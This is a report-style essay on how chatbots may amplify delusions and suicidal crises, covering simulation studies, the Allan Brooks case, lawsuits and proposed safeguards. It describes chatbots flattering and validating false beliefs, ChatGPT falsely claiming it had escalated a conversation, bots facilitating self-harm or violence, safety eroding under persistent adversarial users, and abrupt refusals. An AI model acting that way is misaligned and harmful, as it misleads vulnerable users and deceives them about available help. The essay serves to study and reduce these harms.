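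Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) call the mechanism "bidirectional belief amplification" in *Technological folie à deux*. "Folie à deux" is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. The paper, published in *Nature Mental Health*, is the final version of a July 2025 preprint. Both versions have the same authors, argument and simulation, so they count as one piece of evidence.

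The loop begins when a person voices a belief, for instance that colleagues are plotting against them. The chatbot tends to affirm it, partly because companies train chatbots on ratings from people, who often prefer answers that agree with them. The person becomes more certain and says so. The chatbot bases its next reply on the conversation so far, including those stronger words, so it starts from a more extreme position. The person may also come to prefer the chatbot to friends who argue, and then hears fewer objections.

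Dohnány and colleagues include stored memory in their diagram of the loop, and unprompted messages are a natural extension of it. Suppose the woman who stopped her medication writes one night in June that she has never had so many ideas. The bot calls this a creative breakthrough, and the software saves "User is having a creative breakthrough". By Thursday she has slept and begun to have doubts, but the bot messages her, "How's the breakthrough going?" Her sister would recognise the signs of mania, but doesn't know about the conversation. A saved note that nothing ever helps could carry despair forward in the same way. It is plausible that a bot would bring a saved belief into later conversations like this, given how often models in PersistBench deferred to stored beliefs.

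To test whether a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other's paranoia, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a worried employee and another play the chatbot. Each conversation lasted ten turns and began with the employee asking whether coworkers had left them out of lunch on purpose. A third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. The coefficient was 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user.

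This is weak evidence about people, because no person took part. The researchers also told each chatbot what character to adopt, and some of those characters were designed to reinforce paranoia. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at UK clinics. The team still calls many aspects of the proposal speculative and does not know how common the loop is.

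### A small model of conviction

A little arithmetic shows how frequent contact and isolation could combine. The numbers here are invented and not fitted to any data.

Let x be how convinced a person is of a belief, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (certain). Each contact with an affirming bot closes a fraction a of the gap between x and 1. Each outside check, such as a talk with a sceptical sister, removes a fraction c of x. With n contacts and m checks a week, the weekly change is roughly

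na(1 − x) − mcx

Conviction stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at

x = na / (na + mc)

With a and c both at 0.05, this gives the following levels.

| Bot contacts a week | Outside checks a week | Conviction settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 7 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 3.5 | 0.80 |

Unprompted messages could raise n and privacy could lower m. Either change alone has a moderate effect, but together they turn even odds into four to one. Memory would probably act on a, since a reply that builds on last week's conclusion may persuade more than one that starts afresh. A person who starts at 0.5 and moves to the last row changes fairly quickly, reaching about 0.67 after one week and 0.78 after three. In this model, frequent contact is harmful only if the bot affirms the belief, because a bot that questioned it would count among the checks.

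The most important thing the model leaves out is feedback. It keeps n and m fixed however convinced the person becomes, but a convinced person may write to the bot more and see friends less. Suppose there are 14x contacts and 14(1 − x) checks a week, so that both are 7 when x is 0.5. If a is 0.06 and c is 0.05, conviction no longer settles at a middle level. It climbs from 0.5 to 0.8 in about ten weeks and continues towards certainty. If the two values are swapped, it fades away. A small difference between how persuasive the bot is and how persuasive other people are could therefore decide the outcome.

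The model also leaves out sleep, drugs and illness, and counts a five-minute chat the same as a five-hour one. It assumes that every outside check weakens the belief, although some arguments make people hold it more firmly. It also treats despair and belief in a grand scientific theory alike, though a friend's doubts may affect them quite differently.

### How safety changes in a long conversation

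A bot may also become less safe as a conversation goes on. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested this with three open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each conversation began with a harmful request, either for medical advice that should come from a professional or for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a separate program, Llama Guard, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

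In the short test, the researchers followed every branch of a conversation in which each side had two possible messages at each step. This became impractical beyond the sixth reply, so in the long test they followed 2,500 single conversations for each model and request, up to the 51st reply.

| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
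| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

At least two-thirds of each decline had happened by the sixth reply, which a real user could reach in a few minutes. Safety kept falling after that even though the simulated user's messages became milder, so the model's earlier concessions may have influenced its later replies. However, Llama Guard may have labelled some messages as mild when the simulated user was pursuing the same aim indirectly. Salmani and Lewis do not attribute the declines to length alone, because repetition and accumulated history increased along with it.

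The experiment used small models, neither request concerned suicide or delusions, and nothing carried over between conversations. A person in crisis is also not an attacker, though they may be just as persistent. The experiment suggests that a good first answer guarantees little, but it is weaker evidence of what happens to vulnerable users.

A chatbot's responses do not inevitably get worse as a conversation gets longer. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of conversations about suicide and self-harm that ran to 40 turns. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version was more stable.

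### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his son showed him a video about it. Over the next 21 days he spent about 300 hours talking to the chatbot. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics, that it could break the encryption protecting the internet, and that he had to warn the authorities.

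Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They run to more than a million words, of which Brooks wrote only about 90,000. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. He told Fortune that these tools could detect the excessive validation but that nothing in OpenAI's safety process acted on the signal (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*).

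Brooks had doubts throughout. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025), and it reassured him each time. About eight hours after the question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and it answered, "Not even remotely crazy."

Other people did not correct him either. The friend he confided in was excited by the discovery and slightly jealous. Most of the experts he wrote to never replied, and ChatGPT explained their silence as a sign of how serious his findings were. He finally described the theory to Google's chatbot Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". When he then confronted ChatGPT, it admitted that the work was not real.

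ChatGPT then falsely told Brooks that it had escalated the conversation and that OpenAI staff would review it as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not escalate conversations for review. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. OpenAI told Fortune that the conversations involved an earlier version and that it had since improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress.

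It isn't clear how much memory contributed. ChatGPT's ability to draw on past chats was new and on by default. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read parts of the transcript, told the Times that this might make such episodes worse, because opening a new chat is no longer really a fresh start. No ChatGPT model of the time could take in a million words at once, so the chatbot's later replies must have depended on the recent part of the conversation, on whatever the software had carried over, or on both.

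But a long conversation may have been enough by itself. The Times gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fewer than 20 messages from the exchange and asked each to write the next reply. Neither had any stored memory of Brooks, yet both endorsed his theory much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had rejected it when Brooks described it in a new conversation. The earlier messages evidently made a great difference, even without a memory feature. Measuring what memory added would require rerunning the conversation with the feature switched off.

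Clinicians disagreed about whether Brooks had been psychotic. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages for the Times saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and pointed to his cannabis use. His therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks denied that cannabis had played a part, since he had used it for decades without psychological problems.

### What 19 people's chat logs contain

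The largest collection of such transcripts covers 19 people who believe, or whose families believe, that a chatbot harmed them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label all 391,562 messages for 28 features. The model's labels matched the researchers' own about 78% of the time. Two researchers checked every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts.

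The messages come from 4,761 conversations. Conversations averaged about 82 messages, but the median was only 14, so most were short and a few were extremely long. After a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the bot, conversations lasted more than twice as long as they did after other messages. Moore and colleagues accept that this could work in either direction, because romance may keep people talking or people who are already deeply involved may turn to romance.

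Some users found their own ways to carry a chatbot's memory between conversations. One asked the bot for a ritual text that would preserve its personality, then pasted the text into many conversations and kept refining it. The bot called the text a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding". With the memory feature switched off, this user could still have carried the shared story forward, though with more effort. Several people feared that the company would erase "their" chatbot, and devised tests to check that it was still the same one.

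Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The bots acknowledged the feelings in about two-thirds of these cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. Users' messages about violence towards others numbered 82. The paper says in one place that the bots encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of those cases and in another place that they did so in 33%, so the exact rate is uncertain, though both figures are far too high.

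### What the lawsuits allege about memory

Several people who went through delusional episodes, or whose partners did, say the trouble began around 10 April 2025, when ChatGPT gained access to users' entire chat histories. In *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*, Harrison Dupré reports on two husbands who compared notes and realised that both their marriages had begun to fall apart after the update. Each man's wife believed she had found a spiritual world inside ChatGPT.

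Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur, had told ChatGPT about growing up in an abusive religious community, and says it became fixated on painful moments from that time. Its long-term memory is the only explanation he has for its hold over him. According to CBS News, he spent six months building a therapy chatbot inspired by ChatGPT, often working until two in the morning, and withdrew from his family. Then he saw a television report about Allan Brooks.

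The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o later the same month. Anyone who became ill in May had been exposed to both changes. Users could easily have blamed the memory feature for flattery that came from the new version of the model.

The family of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old man from Colorado who died by suicide, makes the most specific claim about memory. Their lawsuit alleges that GPT-4o "stored and referenced user information across conversations in order to create deeper intimacy". In the logs of Gordon's last conversation, ChatGPT refers to earlier talks about his childhood and interests as it helps him romanticise death. The logs are good evidence that memory shaped those replies, but we can't tell from them whether he would have lived if the replies had been less personal.

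Adam Raine's parents likewise allege that ChatGPT's memory of their son kept him engaged. He died in April 2025. By Morrin's account, his months of conversation with ChatGPT included more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The suit alleges that ChatGPT eventually gave him instructions and offered to help write a note. In its answer to the court in November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed misuse of the product. It argued that Adam had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. OpenAI's claims and the allegations could all be true, because a chatbot that repeatedly recommends a helpline can still give a dangerous answer at another time.

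Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to Salmani and Lewis's summary of the complaint, he had become attached over several months to a chatbot that failed to redirect conversations about suicide and sometimes reinforced them. Garcia also accused the company of designing its product to keep children engaged. These claims are mainly about attachment and what the chatbot wrote, and much less about stored notes. Character.AI argued that free-speech law protected its chatbots' output. In January 2026, the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle, so the claims about causation have not been tested at trial.

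Harrison Dupré counts more than 20 individual lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for psychological harm, physical harm or death, and says many of the suits against OpenAI are ongoing. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, defends its safety work and says its newer models are less sycophantic. Legal complaints like these can contain genuine transcripts, but lawyers choose the passages, and their allegations about a company's motives are unproven.

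### Would it have happened anyway?

Some of the people in these cases were already ill. Alex Taylor, 35, had already been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder. According to Nolan, Taylor came to believe that he had met a conscious being inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed her. Police shot him dead in April 2025 after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. His belief came out of his conversations with the bot. A chatbot can therefore shape what a delusion is about, and whom the person blames, without having caused the underlying illness.

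The case report *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman who became psychotic while using ChatGPT. She recovered in hospital on medication, and her doctors noted possible bipolar disorder. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted an antidepressant and a stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, and became unwell again three months later after losing sleep on a trip. Any of these could have contributed. Lost sleep and chatbot use also aren't fully separate explanations, because a bot can keep someone talking until four in the morning.

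The published cases look more alike and more severe than chatbot use in general because of how they were selected. The Human Line Project, a support group that supplied some of Moore's transcripts, began with Etienne Brisson searching Reddit for people with similar stories. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Brisson wrote to about 25 people in the first week and heard back from around ten, and that six of those cases involved a death or a hospital stay. This is alarming, but it doesn't show how often chatbot users come to harm. Moore and colleagues also left out transcripts without signs of delusion, which was reasonable for a study of delusional conversations but means their data can't show how these people differ from heavy users who stayed well.

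Companies also choose what to publish, and Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that they tend to release findings that reflect well on them. The families' cases may therefore overstate the problem and the companies' figures may understate it, but we have no reason to think these errors cancel out.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. Among the 700 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in 2025, that would be 175,000 people a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many of them would probably talk to it about their new beliefs, so reporters could find many such cases. But if ChatGPT raised the rate by only 1%, another 1,750 people a year would fall ill, and no one could detect the increase from individual stories.

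OpenAI may have the data for a better comparison, between free users outside the European Union, who got memory automatically, and free users inside it, who did not. If the sycophantic model reached both groups, a difference in later crises between otherwise similar users would point to memory as a cause. The groups differ in language and health care, so researchers would need to compare how each group changed over time. They would also need health records or another measure of crisis, since chat logs could miss people who stopped writing when they became ill.

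On present evidence, chatbots very likely made some of these episodes worse. Brooks is the clearest example, because he kept asking ChatGPT whether the idea was real, it kept telling him it was, and his belief collapsed soon after another source disagreed. The evidence that chatbot memory was the deciding factor is weaker, since it comes from laboratory tests of sycophancy, a few transcripts and the recollections of people looking for an explanation.

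There is even less evidence about unprompted messages, with very few documented cases in which one set off a crisis. Brooks started his conversation by asking about pi, and Bue, the retired chef who died on his way to meet a Meta chatbot, started his by typing a single letter. The complaints by the Raine, Garcia and Gordon families, as reported, concern what bots wrote after a conversation had started. Such cases may be rare partly because few of the people involved were using a general-purpose assistant that wrote first. Most of these events took place before OpenAI released Pulse in September 2025 and a year or more before Meta released Muse.

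### Tests that follow the person as well as the text

Morrin's proposals, published in JMIR Mental Health, would address several of these gaps. Many safety tests grade only a chatbot's final reply, and those with several turns often stop at five turns. Morrin wants evaluators to grade the whole dialogue, report when the first warning sign appears, and check short tests against much longer conversations. Evaluators would also record whether the bot recalls something from memory, then validates it, then escalates. That sequence is close to the proposed loop, and evaluators could test for it with memory on and off.

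Testers also need to use the product that people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that evaluators almost always connect to models through developer access rather than the ordinary app, and it compares the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. An ordinary account may have memory turned on and a different system prompt, so a model that passes a test through developer access could fail it in the app, or the reverse.

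Even a perfect reading of a transcript can miss the user's state of mind. Two people can write nearly the same words when one is calm and the other is close to a crisis, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Morrin therefore suggests asking participants after each conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would then follow their sleep and behaviour. With consent, they could also link donated transcripts to hospital admissions, changes of medication and self-harm. This would finally provide denominators, the number of users among whom the harm occurred.

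Linking intimate conversations to health records creates a very sensitive dataset, and someone in a psychotic episode may not be able to consent. It would also be hard to justify assigning vulnerable people to a bot that researchers expect to flatter them. The supervised, low-risk experiments Morrin proposes would be safer but might not reproduce what happens to an isolated person at night.

Morrin also wants researchers to test how a bot ends a dangerous conversation. Many chatbots refuse abruptly when suicide comes up, which Morrin compares to a therapist walking out. People who stop psychotherapy early tend to do worse, and an unplanned disconnection from a crisis line can interrupt efforts to calm the caller. A refusal that looks safe in the transcript may leave the person alone when they most need help, though neither finding proves that a chatbot's refusal does harm.

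## Design safeguards for memory and contact

Operators can make chatbots safer before anyone knows how much memory or unprompted messages contribute to a crisis. Many of the safeguards belong in the ordinary software around the model, where they can work even if the model misjudges a situation. Laws are beginning to require some of these safeguards. Namvarpour and colleagues call such software a "companion harness". It would select which notes the model receives, limit what the model may do, and check each reply before the user sees it. The harness is only a design so far, though most of its parts exist separately.

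### Separate stores for separate settings

Storing memories separately by setting helps keep a chatbot from leaking information between parts of a person's life, or between private chats and public channels. The software labels each note with the setting it came from and searches only the stores that match the current setting. If Dan tells a community bot about his breakup in a direct message, that note never enters the prompt for a public post, so the model can't hint at it.

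Giving a model fewer notes doesn't necessarily make its answers worse. *JustMem* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that selects ten short notes for each question and goes back to the original conversation when the exact wording matters. The system answered 79.6% and 83.4% of questions correctly on two sets of questions about long conversations. With the whole history, the same model scored 57.2% and 77.2% and had to process at least twelve times as much text.

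That test measured recall, not safety, and a relevant memory can still be harmful. In PersistBench, picking only relevant memories reduced leakage but hardly changed sycophancy.

Separation can also keep relevant health information from the model. The woman who stopped her medication in March might ask in June, in a chat about work, for help with a flood of business ideas. If the note about her tablets is in a separate store for health memories, the model won't receive it. An operator could keep warnings in a small extra store that every setting can use, much as ChatGPT does with its safety summaries. But OpenAI limits those summaries to self-harm and harm to others, so they wouldn't cover mania that involves neither, or a belief like Allan Brooks's that he had broken the internet's encryption.

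### Expiry dates and limits on guesses

Expiry dates on stored notes keep a chatbot from treating a user's temporary state as permanent. The software gives each note a lifetime suited to its content, perhaps a few days for a mood and a month for a change in medication. When that time is up, it deletes the note or asks the user whether it is still true. Some facts should not expire, because a widower should not have to tell a chatbot every six months that his wife has died. The case for expiry rests on the errors that old notes cause, not yet on trial evidence that it helps users.

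Some safeguards limit what a chatbot can save about traits it infers, including guesses such as "User wants to stop lithium". The strictest rule is to save no guesses about health, sexuality or state of mind. A milder rule is to label each guess as a guess and link it to the words it was based on, so that the model receives it as a possibility rather than a fact.

Anthropic chose a third approach when it added memory to Claude in October 2025. It instructs Claude to ignore sensitive attributes unless the user asks otherwise or a safe answer depends on them. This keeps the information available for an emergency, but the model has to recognise the emergency and be discreet the rest of the time. A ban on saving sensitive information is more dependable, but it means that a bot won't remember a user's panic attacks in crowds unless the user asks it to.

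### Inspection and deletion

A list of memories lets people correct mistakes, but only if it shows everything the model can use. Jarin and colleagues audited ChatGPT and found that its list did not. Namvarpour and colleagues therefore want the user's controls to act on the same data that shapes the replies. Each entry could also show its date and the message it came from, which is feasible because the notes in JustMem already link to their source.

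When a user deletes a memory entry, the software should also delete anything it derived from that entry and offer to delete the original message. Claude does part of this when a user deletes a chat, using a nightly update meant to remove whatever its memory drew from that chat. In the audit, full deletion worked far better on Claude than on ChatGPT.

A clear list of saved memories is also easy for a controlling partner to read if they pick up the phone, so the list needs its own lock. Letting users review the list does little to correct a mistake that they also believe. For example, a woman in a manic episode may be delighted to read "User is having a creative breakthrough" and leave it uncorrected.

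### Instructions against fostering dependence

Anthropic's instructions for Claude's memory tell the model to take special care not to let users become emotionally attached to it or dependent on it. Claude should keep a professional distance and watch for signs of dependence. It should also never apply memories that discourage honest feedback, such as a saved preference for lavish praise. This second instruction is easier to defend because it targets a specific failure, sycophancy caused by memory, and takes nothing useful from the user.

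The first safeguard's list of signs of dependence includes harmless remarks such as "talking to you helps". Someone who says this may see friends every week, and an isolated person who says it may feel rejected by a cooler reply.

A separate program could monitor conversations for unhealthy attachment and intervene only when it finds some. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), a small feasibility study, used Claude Opus 4.1 to judge five times whether a conversation had become parasocial, meaning the user had formed a one-sided bond. The operator can choose a tolerant, balanced or conservative threshold for acting on the five verdicts. This method requires five extra model calls per message, and it could flag users who are attached but not dependent, such as a widower who talks fondly to a bot for ten minutes each evening.

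Instructions may also change a chatbot's behavior very little. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 tell ChatGPT not to encourage emotional dependence or start referring to itself as a friend. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute of the American group Common Sense Media, tested 168 prompts on these matters on teenage accounts before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode with an updated version of the rules. Most answers were functionally identical. Both times, when a tester wrote that their friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

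OpenAI has reported better results from changing the model itself. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an update made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. Experts who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about emotional reliance found 42% fewer undesired answers, a smaller but perhaps more trustworthy gain. In OpenAI's automated test on mental health, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that the company built its new tests from cases its models handled badly, so the error rates don't describe average use.

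### Rules for unprompted messages

The safeguards for contact are simpler, and software can enforce most of them without judging anyone's state of mind.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | How it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Messages that the user never chose | Reminders, updates and check-ins each stay off until the user turns them on | A withdrawn person may never turn on check-ins |
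| Stated reason | Re-engagement that looks like concern | Each message names the request or note behind it | The reason may show private details on a locked screen |
| Quiet hours | Messages that interrupt sleep or target insomnia | The software holds messages until morning | Some news arrives late |
| Cap that ignores replies | More contact for people who can't ignore the bot | The software counts messages sent, answered or not | People who enjoy the messages get fewer |
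| No guilt or pleading | Pressure to stay or come back | A check rejects the message before it goes out | Fictional characters become less dramatic |

The cap matters most for dependent users, because a rule that stops messages only when people ignore the bot can leave it messaging mainly dependent users, as in the invented example of 10,000 users. Reminders and task updates that the user set up should not count towards the cap, or the bot could fail to tell someone that their train was cancelled. This exemption would give operators an incentive to label re-engagement messages as updates, so it should cover only tasks that the user created.

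During quiet hours, an app can either hold the bot's messages or lock the user out. ChatGPT locks linked teenagers out during the Quiet Hours a parent sets. Common Sense Media found that a tester could get around the lock by changing the device's time zone, and recommends enforcing the parent's schedule regardless of the device's clock. The test did not measure whether teenagers slept more. For adults, holding messages is better, since a lockout would remove a source of comfort when few others are available.

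Limits should also apply across all of a person's conversations. Common Sense Media's testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions in which they sent close to 400 prompts across several chats.

A ban on messages that make users feel guilty needs more than a list of forbidden words. "There's something I've been meaning to tell you" contains no pleading, but hints like it kept people chatting longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. A message can also direct someone away from the bot. *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (2026) suggests using holidays and times of day to encourage people to see others, for example by proposing that someone ring their sister at New Year.

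### Deciding whether to send one message

An operator could combine these rules into a procedure that the software runs just before it sends anything.

1. If the person has an open crisis alert, leave contact to the people handling it.
2. If the user has not turned on this kind of message, don't send it.
3. State the reason in one sentence. If the message would be worthless to the user unless they replied, don't send it.
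4. If the note behind the message has expired, is a guess or belongs to another setting, don't send it.
5. If the user has reached the weekly cap, don't send it, even if they answered every earlier message.
6. If the text contains guilt, pleading, a teaser or a claim to have feelings, rewrite it without them or drop it.
7. If it is quiet hours, hold the message until they end, then start again at step 1.

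Suppose a man who lives alone turned on evening check-ins. Under the operator's old rules, the chatbot messaged him every night, and for the past week he has replied at 2 a.m. each time. A system that learns from replies would start messaging him at 2 a.m. The operator has now adopted the procedure, with a cap of three messages a week and quiet hours from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. On Thursday the software drafts "Can't sleep again? I'm here." at 1:55 a.m., which is within quiet hours.

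The man has no open alert and has turned on check-ins, so the draft passes steps 1 and 2. It fails step 3 because the only reason to send it is that he usually replies at this hour. If he left it unanswered, it would do nothing for him and might wake him.

Suppose that on Tuesday he asked the bot to wish him luck before a housing hearing on Thursday afternoon. He would recognise the reason for a message about the hearing, and the message would be based on a recent note. If he has already had three check-ins since Monday, the cap at step 5 blocks the message. If he has had two, it passes and then waits at step 7 until 8 a.m. A stricter reading would exempt the message from the cap because he asked for it, so the operator has to decide which category such requests belong to.

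During quiet hours the bot does not message first, but a user who writes at 2 a.m. still gets an answer. If the user has been awake at this hour all week, the bot can mention it and ask how they are sleeping. A nurse on night shifts can move their quiet hours to the day. Someone in a manic episode could make the same change, which would let the bot message them at night, so the operator might delay any such change by 24 hours.

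### What a crisis detector would flag

Step 1 depends on a crisis detector, a program that scans conversations for signs of danger. Its sensitivity is the share of people in crisis that it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else that it does not flag.

Suppose that 1,500 of a million users are in crisis, and the detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It flags 1,350 of the 1,500 and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, or 12%, are correct. In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and a share p of users in crisis,

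share of flags that are correct = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

The table keeps sensitivity at 90% and varies the other two.

| In crisis, per million | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 1,500 | 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 700 | 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |

The last row might describe a service for people who have recently left a psychiatric hospital. The same detector is much more useful there because far more of the service's users are in crisis.

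The assumed rate of 1,500 per million matches OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Santa Clara University cites 800 million weekly users for that time, which makes this 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania was 0.07%, the rate in the table's third row.

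These estimates count only people who revealed a crisis in a way OpenAI could detect, so the number in crisis is probably higher. OpenAI's detection also seems more specific than the detector in the example. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of users would have produced an estimate above 1%, not 0.15%, unless OpenAI had corrected for its errors.

With 800 million users, the example's detector would raise about 9 million flags a week. Spending five minutes on each would take nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers. It therefore makes sense to match the response to how certain the operator is that a flag is right. Showing a helpline number under a reply does little harm if the flag is wrong, but calling someone's mother can do a lot.

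A second check makes the serious responses more accurate but misses more people. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones. They would send alerts for 1,215 people in crisis and about 200 others, so 86% of alerts would be right. But they would send no alert for 285 of the original 1,500 people in crisis.

### Trusted contacts and parental alerts

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, an adult user can nominate one other adult in advance as a trusted contact, who must accept within a week. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to get in touch with them first. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* reports that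 the alert contains no chat content, only a general notice that self-harm came up and a suggestion to reach out. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

Letting users nominate someone to receive alerts addresses the absence of anyone else in a private conversation and gives the user a good deal of control. But people must set it up while they are well enough to think ahead. Someone with no friends has nobody to nominate, and a nominated person may be asleep when the alert arrives.

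For teenagers, the contact is a parent who has linked accounts with them. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says that parents can't read the conversations by default, and that in rare cases of possible serious self-harm OpenAI shares only what a parent or emergency responder needs to protect the teenager. These alerts reach only families who link accounts, and Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, argue from experience with social media that most families get no help from parental controls because people don't understand or adopt them.

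An alert system for children needs a way to contact another adult or a crisis service when a parent may be the danger. One of Common Sense Media's fictional teenagers, 14-year-old Amara, lived with an abusive father, and a tester playing a teenager in crisis wrote that contacting her dad would get her killed.

### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and settings that it applies to accounts it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

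In the tests on new accounts linked to a parent's, testers played Amara and three other teenagers. Each conversation contained explicit disclosures and lasted from under five minutes to an hour. OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour, but these tests produced no alerts.

OpenAI then told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer than that and some had not, and the group stands by its conclusion that alerts depend on weeks of history. The delay weakens that conclusion, because the accounts that did produce alerts had also been linked for much longer. But it can't explain why other accounts linked for more than three hours produced no alerts. Under either explanation, there is a period when a family may not receive alerts.

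In the longer tests, which ran for weeks, parents' accounts received four alerts. The two sent before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two sent after the launch came within an hour. The later alerts didn't give the time of the conversation, and no more came when the testers kept discussing suicide and eating disorders. By comparison, some apps designed for teenagers' mental health phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

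Three child and adolescent psychiatrists also chose 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, and testers recorded what ChatGPT's answers contained.

| Answers that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, professional or other medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
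| Used urgent language such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

On the prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of answers naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. Before the launch, nearly every ChatGPT answer contained a question, often a check such as whether the teenager felt faint, but only 13% did afterwards. ChatGPT still offered to keep talking. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, the app asked the tester to rate it in the App Store.

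These results are better than the rating suggests. Clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT refused to help hide an eating disorder from a parent. Involving an adult may help a 13-year-old more than giving them a phone number. The test can't show that teen mode caused the changes, because OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between the two rounds. The group also did not measure how closely its scorers agreed. Even with these limits, an answer that fails to ask whether the teenager is safe is inadequate.

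Teen mode also doesn't protect a child if ChatGPT fails to identify them as a minor. On accounts registered to 19-year-olds, testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, mentioned middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT repeated the age correctly but never switched on the protections.

### Adler's recommendations

Steven Adler's advice, drawn from the transcripts of Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT, is mostly that companies should use what they already have. The easiest step is to make sure the chatbot describes its own abilities accurately. ChatGPT falsely claimed to have escalated Brooks's conversation, so Adler suggests giving the model an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them truthfully. A false promise of human review is especially dangerous because a person who believes help is coming may stop looking for it.

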